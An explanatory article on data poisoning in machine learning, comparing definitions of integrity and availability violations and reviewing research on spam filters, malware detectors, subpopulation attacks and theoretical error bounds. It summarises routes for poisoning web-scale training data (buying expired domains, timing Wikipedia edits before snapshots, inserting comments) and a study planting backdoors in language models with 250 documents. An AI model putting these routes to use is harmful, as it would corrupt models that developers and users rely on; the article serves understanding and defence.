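# Integrity and availability violations in machine learning: how poisoned training data can break a model for every input

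## How a model learns from data that an attacker can reach

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, intrusion detectors, image classifiers and language models.

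An attack on a spam filter can cause a narrow failure, now called an integrity violation, or a broad one, now called an availability violation. Suppose a company filters its staff's mail and has asked several contractors to bid for a job. One contractor could hide a rival's bid by getting the filter to associate the rival's name and products with spam. The bid would then land in a folder that hardly anyone reads, while the rest of the mail would arrive as usual. A spammer could instead make the filter block most legitimate mail, so that the company switches it off and the staff see the spammer's advertisements. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described both scenarios in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* and tested them on a popular filter called SpamBayes.

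### Training, errors and retraining

A spam filter of this sort is a classifier: a program that sorts inputs into classes, here spam and legitimate mail. Nobody writes its rules by hand. In the training stage a learning algorithm receives messages together with their correct labels and looks for the rule that fits them best. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the common form of that search:

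f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

Here x is a message, y its label and f a candidate rule. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the rule is on that message, ρ penalises complicated rules, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each training message adds one term to the sum, and the formula does not include who sent it. At deployment, the finished model classifies new mail that has no label yet.

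It can then go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a harmless item that the model classifies as harmful, such as a customer's order in the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful item that it classifies as harmless. With invented but plausible numbers, a healthy filter might handle 1,000 messages like this:

| | Marked as spam | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 380 | 20 (false negatives) | 400 |
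| Legitimate mail | 3 (false positives) | 597 | 600 |

The filter classifies 977 of 1,000 messages correctly, or 97.7%. If it also blocks the rival's bid, false positives rise from three to four and accuracy falls to 97.6%, a change too small to notice amid ordinary weekly variation. If it blocks 540 of the 600 legitimate messages, accuracy drops to 44%, even though it catches as much spam as before.

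Training works because future mail tends to resemble past mail, so a rule that makes few mistakes on the training data should make few later on. The resemblance fades as businesses and scams change, so operators periodically retrain their models on some or all of the data they have accumulated. Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains about once a week. The retraining window is the span of past data used each time.

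Retraining also gives an attacker repeated chances to influence the model. In an earlier paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out that the current model often selects or labels some of the data for the next one, so a weak attack can gain strength over many rounds. Keeping all past data helps defend against this. They report that, for one simple anomaly detector that never discards data, the number of data points an attacker must control grows exponentially with how far the attacker wants to move the model. However, such a detector also adapts less and less to legitimate change.

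### How outsiders' data gets in

Email is the clearest example. Nelson and colleagues assume that the victim will train on some of the attacker's messages, and they check this assumption against the usual ways of running a filter. A filter that retrains on all incoming mail will train on whatever the attacker sends. If people label the training mail by hand, they will correctly mark the attacker's messages as spam, and the filter will train on them with that label. A filter that retrains only on its own mistakes is harder to reach, but an attacker may be able to write messages that it misclassifies. Webmail services also collect spam reports from users. According to Google's help page *Report spam in Gmail*, Google receives a copy of any reported message and may analyse it, and Gmail identifies similar mail more efficiently as the user reports more. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely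 that people in a small organisation would mislabel mail to damage their own filter, but some users of a public webmail service may be malicious.

Intrusion detectors often learn from unlabeled network traffic. Huang and colleagues studied one that measured traffic volume on each link of a backbone network and recalculated the normal pattern every week from the previous week's data. Anyone who can send traffic over those links can influence that pattern. In their experiments, the operator discarded everything the current detector had flagged before retraining it, so the attacker's traffic affected the new pattern only where the detector had missed it. Detectors that guard industrial plants are vulnerable in a similar way, because operators retrain them on live sensor readings to keep up with gradual drift in the equipment.

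Developers of malware detectors get many of their samples from services such as VirusTotal, where users can submit files and more than 70 antivirus engines scan them. According to *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), developers usually label a training file as malicious once the number of engines that flag it passes a threshold. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) assumes that attackers can't control these labels directly. Lan and colleagues showed that attackers can still influence them, because many engines react to small known patterns that can appear in an otherwise harmless program.

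In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to get harmless files labeled as malware and malware labeled as harmless, without knowing anything about the detectors that would later train on the files. When 13 antivirus engines stood in for a public scanning service, the eight detectors they trained misclassified an average of 92% of the chosen targets. The results on VirusTotal itself were more mixed. Harmless files passed the thresholds that developers commonly use to label malware, but the finding for altered malware was weaker, showing only that it drew fewer alarms.

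Large image and language models learn from web pages, and outsiders own or can edit many of these. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, without the images. When a domain name on the list expires, a new owner can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two such collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Developers also train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are taken on a predictable schedule. An attacker can therefore make a malicious edit just before a snapshot, and the copy can keep it even if volunteers revert it within minutes. Carlini and colleagues also searched two image collections for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison them, and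 found none.

Text that an attacker posts on a web page may be filtered out before it reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of getting through for comments under web articles, using simulated insertions to avoid tampering with live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013) that an attempt to insert a comment on a random page gets it into the training data.

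Although that is little for any one page, it is a lot for an automated campaign. By comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, one of those training sets. The estimate counts every page with comments as one where the attacker can post, so moderation and log-in requirements would lower it. Online advertisements did not work as a way to insert text, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

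In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to its parameters to a central server, which combines them. A hostile participant can send any change without first producing bad data. Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify this attack separately, as model poisoning.

Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of controlling someone else's training process. Their examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within 24 hours of its release in 2016, and campaigns around the same time in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. They also cite an incident in which someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal so that classifiers would misclassify that ransomware family. In each case, the system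 was still learning from new data after its release.

### Changing the model or changing the input

In a more familiar attack, spammers misspell the words that would mark their messages as spam, which changes the message but not the filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, calls such messages adversarial inputs and treats data poisoning as a separate type of attack. Vassilev and colleagues call the technique evasion. Evasion is a test-time attack, meaning that it happens after training, when the model is in use.

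Poisoning can harm people whose mail the attacker cannot alter, because it changes the rule that the filter applies to everybody's mail. A contractor can use it to get a rival's bid blocked, which it could not do by disguising its own mail. Some attacks, such as backdoors, require both poisoning and a change to the input. The attacker first poisons the training data so that the model ties a particular pattern, the trigger, to a wrong answer, and later puts the trigger into an input.

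### How much the attacker controls

Huang and colleagues use two models to describe what a poisoning attacker can do. In the insertion model, the attacker fully controls a small number of training examples and has no control over the rest. This model suits email, where a spammer can write anything in the body of a message but can get only a limited number of messages into the training set. Such an attack is measured by how many examples it requires.

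In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but only by a limited amount. This suits the backbone detector, where each data point records the traffic on every link during one time interval. Because that includes other people's traffic, the attacker cannot write a data point from scratch. In that study, the attacker could add traffic up to the capacity of the links but could not delay or remove anyone else's. Limiting how many examples each source may supply deals with insertion but does little about alteration, where the limit that matters is on the size of the change.

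The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts messages, words or some other unit. In one of the SpamBayes experiments, the attack messages were 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail, or roughly 86% of the text. The number of poisoned documents can also matter more than the rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes with the same 250 documents. These were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on far more clean text.

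Label control is the attacker's power to decide which label a poisoned example carries. Lan and colleagues distinguish clean-label attacks, which change only an example's content, from label-flip attacks, which change only its label, and dirty-label attacks, which change both. Real cases can fall between these categories, as the antivirus verdicts do.

An attacker with white-box knowledge knows the training data and the model in full. An attacker with black-box knowledge knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user could find out, and anything in between is gray-box. Huang and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as designers of encryption do, and to rely on keeping secret only what they realistically can, such as parts of the training data.

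## How to tell an availability violation from an integrity violation

A mail filter that loses one rival's bid fails differently from one that loses most of the company's mail, but researchers do not agree on how to name the difference. Some define integrity and availability violations by the kind of error the model makes, others by how many inputs it gets wrong. The two definitions give many attacks the same label, but for others, the same experiment can appear under "integrity" in one paper and "availability" in another. Anyone reading a risk assessment therefore needs to know which definition it uses.

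### Three axes and eight classes

The error-type definition belongs to a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues first published in 2006 and extended in 2010. They classify an attack on a learning system along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the finished model already makes. Poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory.
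- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful items past the classifier as false negatives. An availability attack denies service, usually through false positives.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular item. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of items, and the attacker does not mind which of them fail.

Each choice is independent of the other two, which gives eight classes. Barreno and colleagues illustrate them with attacks on a spam filter:

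| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mistrain the filter to let one particular spam through | Mistrain the filter to block a certain message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mistrain the filter to let any of several spams through | Mistrain the filter to block normal mail broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise a chosen spam | Flood one particular inbox with unwanted replies |
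| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam that will get through | Flood any of several inboxes with unwanted replies |

In the causative integrity attack, the spammer first sends harmless-looking messages that contain the words of the planned spam in a different order. A filter that ignores word order learns to associate those words with legitimate email, so it lets the later spam through. The attack fails if the spam campaign starts before the filter has retrained on the earlier messages.

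The exploratory availability attack differs from the others because it can make an inbox unusable without causing a false positive. The spammer puts the victim's address in the sender line of a spam campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, out-of-office replies and angry responses. The filter may classify all of these correctly. "Targeted" here refers to a person, since the flood affects all of that person's mail.

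An attack can be "indiscriminate" without causing widespread damage, because the word describes how flexible the attacker's aim is. A spammer with many variants of one advertisement counts as indiscriminate if any variant will do, even if only one gets through.

Barreno and colleagues also express the axes as costs. The defender's total cost is a sum over the messages that the filter classifies in use:

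Σ C(x, f(x), y)

An integrity attack makes the filter label spam as legitimate, and an availability attack makes it label legitimate messages as spam. Either kind can be targeted, causing errors on a few messages, or indiscriminate, causing errors on many, because the type of violation depends only on the true label and the label the filter gives.

### From the kind of error to its breadth

This scheme works when one class is harmful and the other harmless. Barreno and colleagues limit their analysis to that case and say that extending it to more classes is not straightforward. For example, if a road-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the error is not a false positive or a false negative as a spam filter's would be, because neither sign is harmful.

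A year later, in 2011, Huang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier taxonomy, defined an availability attack differently, as one that causes so many errors, "both false negatives and false positives", that the system becomes effectively unusable. This definition appears in their list of attack types, but just below the list they return to the earlier one and describe an availability violation as the blocking of harmless items.

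Later work on poisoning mostly distinguishes the two violations by breadth. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, begins with separate axes much like those of 2010. It defines an integrity violation as malicious activity that evades detection without compromising normal operation, and an availability violation as a loss of normal function that denies service to legitimate users. But it merges the axes when it sorts actual attacks, putting indiscriminate poisoning under availability and both targeted and backdoor poisoning under integrity.

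Vassilev and colleagues say that this survey inspired their classification in the 2025 NIST taxonomy. They define an availability breakdown generally as interference with other users' timely and reliable access to a system. An integrity violation makes the system perform incorrectly and produce predictions that suit the attacker. For poisoning, they also distinguish attacks by how many samples they affect. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all samples, while targeted and backdoor poisoning affect a small set.

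The breadth definition is based on how many messages x in the cost formula the model misclassifies, regardless of which label replaced which, so it applies to any number of classes. It also gives an operator a rough idea of how visible the damage will be. Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary performance measures such as accuracy usually reveal availability poisoning, but that targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

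NIST is revising the taxonomy and announced a public draft on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The draft, by Hamin, again classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and objectives, among other criteria, and focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. Its categories may change before publication, so the 2025 edition remains the settled reference. NIST's status page lists an error in that edition, on the page where the index of attack types begins, so the body of the document is the safer guide.

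### Where the definitions disagree

The blocked bid is the simplest case that the two definitions classify differently. It is a targeted availability attack by type of error, because a harmless message fails to arrive, but an integrity violation by breadth, because only one message in a thousand goes wrong. Almost no attacks count as targeted availability attacks under the breadth definition, so it leaves out an important fact about the harm, which is that somebody lost access to a service.

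The error-type definition has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the amount of damage. Suppose the invented filter from earlier, which receives 400 spams and 600 legitimate messages, is poisoned so that it delivers 360 of the spams but still blocks only three legitimate messages. Of the 957 messages in users' inboxes, 38% would be spam. By type of error this is purely an integrity violation, even though most people would stop using such a filter.

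Attack detectors cause the most confusion in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning of detectors that guard industrial plants, in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that real attacks later raise no alarm. They classify this as an availability violation, although missed attacks are false negatives, which would make it an integrity violation by type of error. Under the breadth definition, it is an availability violation only if the detector has become useless against attacks in general. If the detector misses only the kind of attack that was imitated and still catches others, it is an integrity violation under that definition too.

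Researchers have classified the attack on the backbone-network detector from the previous section as both an integrity attack and an availability attack. Huang and colleagues, who ran the experiments, call it a targeted integrity attack because the attacker wanted the detector to miss a particular flood of traffic. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) lists the same study among availability attacks.

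When a model has only two classes, a single error can count as either violation, depending on whose goal it defeats. The backbone detector was meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic until legitimate users cannot get through. If it misses an attack, its operator sees an integrity violation, because harmful traffic got past the detector. Customers on the flooded link lose their connection, so for them the same error is an availability violation. A false positive can also be ambiguous. If a filter blocks an automated warning about a break-in, the company loses a legitimate message, as in an availability violation, but the error helps an intruder trying to reach its systems, as in an integrity violation.

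### Broader security usage and slowdown attacks

Some guides to AI security use these words in their older sense from general computer security. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, defines integrity as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify a system. Any successful poisoning breaks that assurance, so the catalogue puts both targeted and indiscriminate poisoning under integrity, even though it compares the effect of the indiscriminate kind to a denial of service.

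*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, classifies attacks by technique and then links each technique to its effects. It links data poisoning to "model malfunction", which it counts as a loss of integrity, and the only effect in its availability category is wasted computation. Kiribuchi et al. chose this arrangement partly because they found the NIST categories repetitive. Model poisoning, for example, has three identifiers in the NIST scheme. Their approach avoids this duplication, but a risk register built on it would have no separate category for a model that poisoning has made useless to everyone.

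Wasted computation should count as an availability violation, because a system can fail its users without making a wrong prediction. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2010 that an attacker could delay or even block other mail by sending a filter many emails with images, which take much longer to analyse than text. Vassilev and colleagues call such methods energy-latency attacks and note that the attacker needs only the ability to send queries. Cinà and colleagues describe a poisoning attack with the same effect, called "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model take longer over each prediction. It suits an attacker whom the victim has hired to train the model, because the victim would reject an inaccurate model but may accept a slow one.

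### Four questions to ask about a failure

Describing a failure before naming it is safer, because no single label fully describes it. The competing definitions depend on the answers to four questions.

1. Which inputs fail? Compare the model's errors with those of an earlier version, or of one trained without the suspect data, on ordinary inputs that the attacker has not touched. Break the results down by group, because an average can conceal a group on which the model has stopped working.
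2. In which direction do they fail? For a detector or filter, count false positives and false negatives separately. With more than two classes, record which class the model confuses with which.
3. Under what condition do they fail? Some failures occur every time the input appears, and others only when it contains a trigger. Ordinary tests can reveal the former but cannot rule out the latter, because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, only the attacker knows the trigger.
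4. Who loses service? Consider separately the people whose inputs the model misjudges, the operator, and anyone the system is supposed to protect.

Under the breadth definition, an attack is an availability violation if it makes the model fail on a large share of ordinary inputs without any trigger. Otherwise, it is an integrity violation. The error-type definition depends only on the direction of the errors. Asking who loses service reveals harm that either label can leave out, such as the rival's lost chance at a contract.

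Here is how six cases come out:

| Case | Which inputs fail | Direction | Condition | Who loses service | By error type | By breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks most legitimate mail | Most legitimate messages | Harmless blocked | Always | All users and the people writing to them | Availability | Availability |
| Filter blocks a rival's bid | One message | Harmless blocked | Always | The rival, and the company awaiting bids | Availability | Integrity |
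| Plant detector misses real attacks | Attacks like those imitated in training, perhaps others | Harmful missed | Always | The operator loses protection | Integrity | Availability if it misses most attacks, otherwise integrity |
| Sign classifier reads stop signs as speed limits | Stop signs carrying the trigger | One sign for another | Only with the trigger | Road users near a marked sign | Unclear | Integrity |
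| Language model writes gibberish | Prompts containing the trigger | Useless output | Only with the trigger | Anyone whose prompt contains it | Unclear | Integrity if the trigger is rare |
| Income model fails on one demographic group | Members of the group | Wrong income bracket | Always | Members of the group | Unclear | In between |

In the sign classifier example from Cinà and colleagues, the model could misclassify any stop sign in the country if somebody attached the trigger to it, so the number of inputs at risk has no fixed limit. Jagielski and colleagues formally define a backdoor's targets as the entire range of ordinary data with the trigger pattern added, and the data that must stay unaffected as the same range without it. Breadth therefore has to mean the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong.

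The same reasoning applies to the language model, where a rare trigger leaves nearly every user with normal answers. If the trigger were a common word, the model would be unusable for most people, and the attack would amount to an availability violation even though it used a backdoor.

### Subpopulation attacks, the middle of the range

The income model in the last row comes from experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced the subpopulation attack. This attack aims to make a model fail on one kind of input, such as a demographic group or a cluster of similar images, but work normally on everything else. The researchers place it between a targeted attack and an availability attack, and they define the whole range with two measures.

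Let F be a rule that picks out the group, so that F(x) = 1 for inputs in it and 0 for all others. Let g be the model trained on clean data and h the model trained on the same data plus the poison. Then:

target damage = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) − 1(g(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1 ]

collateral damage = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) − 1(g(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0 ]

The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over the data. Target damage is therefore the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. The attack is an ordinary targeted attack if F selects a single input, and an availability attack if F selects every input, which leaves none outside the group.

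In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker could add training examples but could not see or change the existing ones. The attacker also had a separate dataset of the same kind and enough computing power to train a comparable model. The researchers chose groups either by known attributes, such as age and race, or by sorting the data into 100 clusters based on how a neural network represented it internally. They then added examples from one group, all with the same wrong label. Clusters were generally easier to attack than groups defined by attributes.

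The table gives results for the larger models when the training data contained about as many poisoned examples as genuine members of the targeted cluster. The results are averages over the five worst-hit clusters, so they show what an attacker who chooses a target well can do and overstate the damage to a typical cluster.

| Task | Target damage (percentage points) | Collateral damage (percentage points) |
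|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Classifying faces by gender (UTKFace) | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) | 12.9 | 0.5 |

In the most damaging case, adding 126 images, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate on one cluster of photographs by 74 percentage points. The attack was much more effective when the attacker knew the victim's type of model. When the attacker formed clusters with a different kind of network, the increase in error on the targeted photographs fell to about 16 points.

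Overall accuracy shows little of this damage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 61.6 points on the targeted group and by 1.3 points on everything else. If the group made up 1% of the data, as the average cluster would, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.9 points (0.01 × 61.6 + 0.99 × 1.3), from 86.3% to 84.4%. About two-thirds of that drop would come from collateral damage outside the group, so an operator could not tell from the total which group had lost most of its correct answers.

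Jagielski and colleagues also explain mathematically how the damage can stay so local. They assume that the training data consist of k separate groups and that the learner decides about each group using only that group's examples. If there are n examples, at least one group has no more than n/k of them. They prove that an attacker then needs to add at most n/k examples to have a better than even chance of changing the model. The attacker in effect outvotes the smallest group, and the more groups the data contain, the smaller the share of poison this takes. Real models fit the assumption only partly. Some groups resisted the attack, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even when there were twice as many poisoned examples as group members.

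In one experiment, a model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The groups in the experiment had between 10 and 100 records each, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a lender or employer relying on such a model could see normal results overall while it became much less reliable for these women.

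Both Cinà and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues classify subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning, and so as integrity violations. This is reasonable for a cluster containing 1% of the data, but a subpopulation attack is broader than a typical targeted attack. *Fragile Giants* (2024) notes that a targeted attacker knows the exact samples in advance, whereas a subpopulation attacker aims at a whole distribution. The model can therefore also fail on inputs that did not exist at the time of the attack, including those from people who join the group later.

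None of these works gives a percentage for how large a group must be before its failure counts as an availability violation, and Huang and colleagues call specificity a continuous spectrum. An incident report can avoid the problem by giving the size of the affected group and the rise in errors inside and outside it, so that readers can apply whichever definition they use.

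## Why a few bad examples can change every prediction

How a model stores what it has learned partly determines how far poisoning damage spreads. Some models keep their training examples and compare each new input with the nearest ones. Most models reduce the examples to a limited set of numbers, called parameters, and use the same numbers for every prediction. A poisoned example that changes one of these numbers can therefore change the prediction for an input that looks nothing like it.

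### Local and shared effects

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. A mislabelled example added by an attacker affects only inputs that lie closer to it than to any genuine example. To corrupt predictions across a whole region, the attacker has to spread such examples throughout it.

A linear classifier calculates a score, w · x + b, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. The weights w, one per feature, and the offset b are its parameters. In a common form of training, each misclassified example x_p with label y_p (+1 or −1) shifts the weights by s·y_p·x_p and the offset by s·y_p, where s is a small step size. The score of any other input x then changes by

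s · y_p · (x_p · x + 1)

The distance between x and x_p does not appear in this expression. Suppose the model has one feature, s is 0.01, and the attacker adds an example at −43 with the label +1. A single step on that example lowers the score of an input at +1 by 0.42 and raises the score of an input at −1 by 0.44, although both inputs are more than 40 units from it. If the attacker instead placed the example at −1 with the same wrong label, the step would leave the score at +1 unchanged and raise the score at −1 by only 0.02.

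In a text classifier whose features record which words are present, x_p · x is the number of words that two messages share, so a poisoned message affects every message that shares a word with it. Neural networks also share parameters between inputs, but the effect depends on how similar two inputs are in the network's internal representation, which is harder to predict.

### Ten points against a nearest-average classifier

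One of the simplest classifiers with shared parameters stores the average of each class and gives each input the label of the closer average. Suppose class A has 100 training examples spread evenly between 0 and 2, averaging +1, and class B has 100 spread evenly between −2 and 0, averaging −1. The boundary is halfway between the averages, at 0, and the classifier makes no mistakes.

An attacker now adds ten examples at −43, all labelled A. The average of A becomes

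(100 × 1 + 10 × (−43)) / 110 = −3

This moves the boundary to −2, halfway between −3 and −1, and reverses the two sides, so that everything above −2 counts as B. The model therefore labels every normal A input as B. It still labels the B inputs correctly, so half of all predictions are wrong if the classes are equally common. If A is legitimate mail and B is spam, the filter blocks all legitimate mail. The poison makes up 4.8% of the training data, and none of it is near the inputs the model gets wrong.

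The attacker could replace the ten examples with a single one at −403 and move the average just as far, because nothing limits how much one example can contribute.

Limiting all values to between −3 and 3 before training removes most of this influence. The poisoned examples then count as −3, so the average of A falls only to 0.64 and the boundary moves to −0.18. To pull the average of A below that of B, the attacker would need more than 100 poisoned examples, more than the number of genuine examples in class A.

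Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must control to push an estimate arbitrarily far. One example is enough to do this to an average, however large the dataset, so its breakdown point is practically zero. The median, or middle value, has a breakdown point of one half. Adding ten poisoned examples at the bottom of the list lowers the median of class A only from 1 to 0.9.

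| Summary of each class | Centre of A after the attack | Boundary | Inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −3 | −2 | 50% |
| Average of capped values | 0.64 | −0.18 | 4.5% |
| Median | 0.9 | −0.05 | 1.25% |

A high breakdown point bounds the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Even with the median, the classifier mislabels some B inputs near the boundary.

### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

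In this example the attacker could work out the poison's effect by hand. In general, the attacker has to find the poison that does the most damage after the learner has trained on it, which means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Huang and colleagues describe this as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker may know that choice.

A formal version for linear classifiers appears in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Let S be the clean training data, P the poison, and C the set of examples that the attacker is able to submit, such as images whose pixel values lie in the valid range. Then:

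Outer problem: choose P to maximise damage(h_P), subject to P ⊆ C and |P| ≤ ε|S|

Inner problem: h_P = argmin over h of Σ ℓ(y, h(x)), summed over all examples in S and P

The inner problem is ordinary training. It is the same for both violations, and so are the limits on the poison. Under the breadth definition, the violations differ only in what the attacker maximises in the outer problem. For an availability violation, this is the error rate over the whole distribution D of ordinary inputs:

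damage(h) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

For an integrity violation, it is the error rate on a chosen set of inputs T, with a condition that the rest stay correct:

damage(h) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) | x in T ], subject to collateral damage ≤ τ

The attacker sets τ low enough for the change to escape notice. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) uses a single form of this kind for both availability and backdoor attacks. The two differ only in which inputs count and which errors the attacker wants.

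An integrity attack must limit collateral damage, which can be impossible against a model with few parameters. Suppose the attacker wants the nearest-average classifier to label an input at 1.2 as B and every other input correctly. The classifier has only one boundary, so putting 1.2 on the wrong side of it also misclassifies a large part of class A. Against a nearest-neighbour classifier, one training example at 1.2 labelled B would be enough.

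The nested problem is hard to solve in practice. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks had to solve the inner problem exactly, which is possible for some classical models but much harder for neural networks. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker found a poor solution.

Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an attacker can always achieve the best result by using the whole budget. For instance, an attacker who may submit ordinary clean examples can use them to fill any budget not needed for harmful poison. The damage from an optimal attack therefore never falls as the budget grows, which provides a partial check on experiments. If an experiment finds less damage at 5% poison than at 3%, the 5% attack was not optimal and its results understate the risk.

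### How much error a small share can force

Some damage is unavoidable whatever the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider an attacker who controls a share η of the training examples, has unlimited computing power, and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner. They prove that no learner can guarantee an error rate below e once η reaches

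e / (1 + e)

Poisoning a share η of the training data can force an error rate of about η / (1 − η), or 1.01% for a share of 1%. This holds under very weak conditions on the set of rules that the learner considers.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same training data but require different predictions. In a simplified version with mail, suppose that newsletters make up 1% of messages and that the learner has no prior information about whether they are legitimate. If they are legitimate, 10,000 genuine training messages include 100 newsletters correctly labelled legitimate, and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled spam. If they are spam, the 100 newsletters are correctly labelled spam, and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled legitimate. The training data is the same in both cases, so whichever label the learner gives newsletters, it is wrong in one of them, with an error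 rate of 1%. The attacker needs 100 of the 10,100 messages, or 0.99%, which is e / (1 + e) for an error rate e of 1%.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as the flip rate is below one half. Random flips would affect newsletters no more than other mail, so most newsletters would keep their correct label.

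The bound is also achievable. Kearns and Li show that a rule with nearly the fewest possible mistakes on a large enough training set has an error rate below e whenever the attacker's share is below e/4. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the best possible error for a fixed rule as about η / (1 − η) and notes that choosing the rule with the fewest training mistakes achieves it. The paper also proves that a learner can halve this error if its predictions may be random. In the newsletter example, such a learner would label each newsletter at random, with equal odds, and get about half of them wrong in either case.

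The limits are higher if the attacker can replace genuine examples rather than only add new ones. An attacker who relabels half of the newsletters makes the two cases indistinguishable with half as many poisoned examples as an attacker who can only add them. The table gives Blanc's results, leaving out a small term that shrinks as the training set grows.

| What the attacker can do with a share η | Best error with a fixed rule | Best error with random predictions |
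|---|---|---|
| Supply that share of the examples | η / (1 − η) | Half of that |
| Replace that share of the genuine examples | 2η | 1.5η, or η if the learner knows how ordinary inputs are distributed |
| Change only the labels of that share | 2η | η |

In all of these cases, a 1% share of poisoned examples forces an error rate of at most about 2% on the best learner. Ten poisoned examples among 210 can force an error rate of 5% on the best learner in the worst case, but they caused 50% in the nearest-average classifier. The other 45 percentage points came from its use of averages. A learner that chose the cut-off with the fewest training mistakes would have left the boundary at 0, misclassifying the ten poisoned examples instead of 100 genuine A examples.

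Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can take too long when there are many features, so practical algorithms usually minimise a smoother penalty that grows with how wrong each prediction is. This gives extreme examples extra influence, and Long and Servedio prove in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* that an attacker may need very little poison as a result. They study linear classifiers on examples scaled to a length of at most 1, with every genuine example at least a distance γ from the correct boundary. For any learner that minimises a convex penalty of this kind, there are data on which an attacker can prevent it from reaching error rate e by poisoning only a fraction 16eγ of the examples. If e is 10% and γ is 0.01, that is 1.6% of the examples, compared with 9.1% under the general limit. They also give an efficient algorithm that avoids convex penalties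 and tolerates somewhat more poison, but its advantage grows only slowly as γ shrinks.

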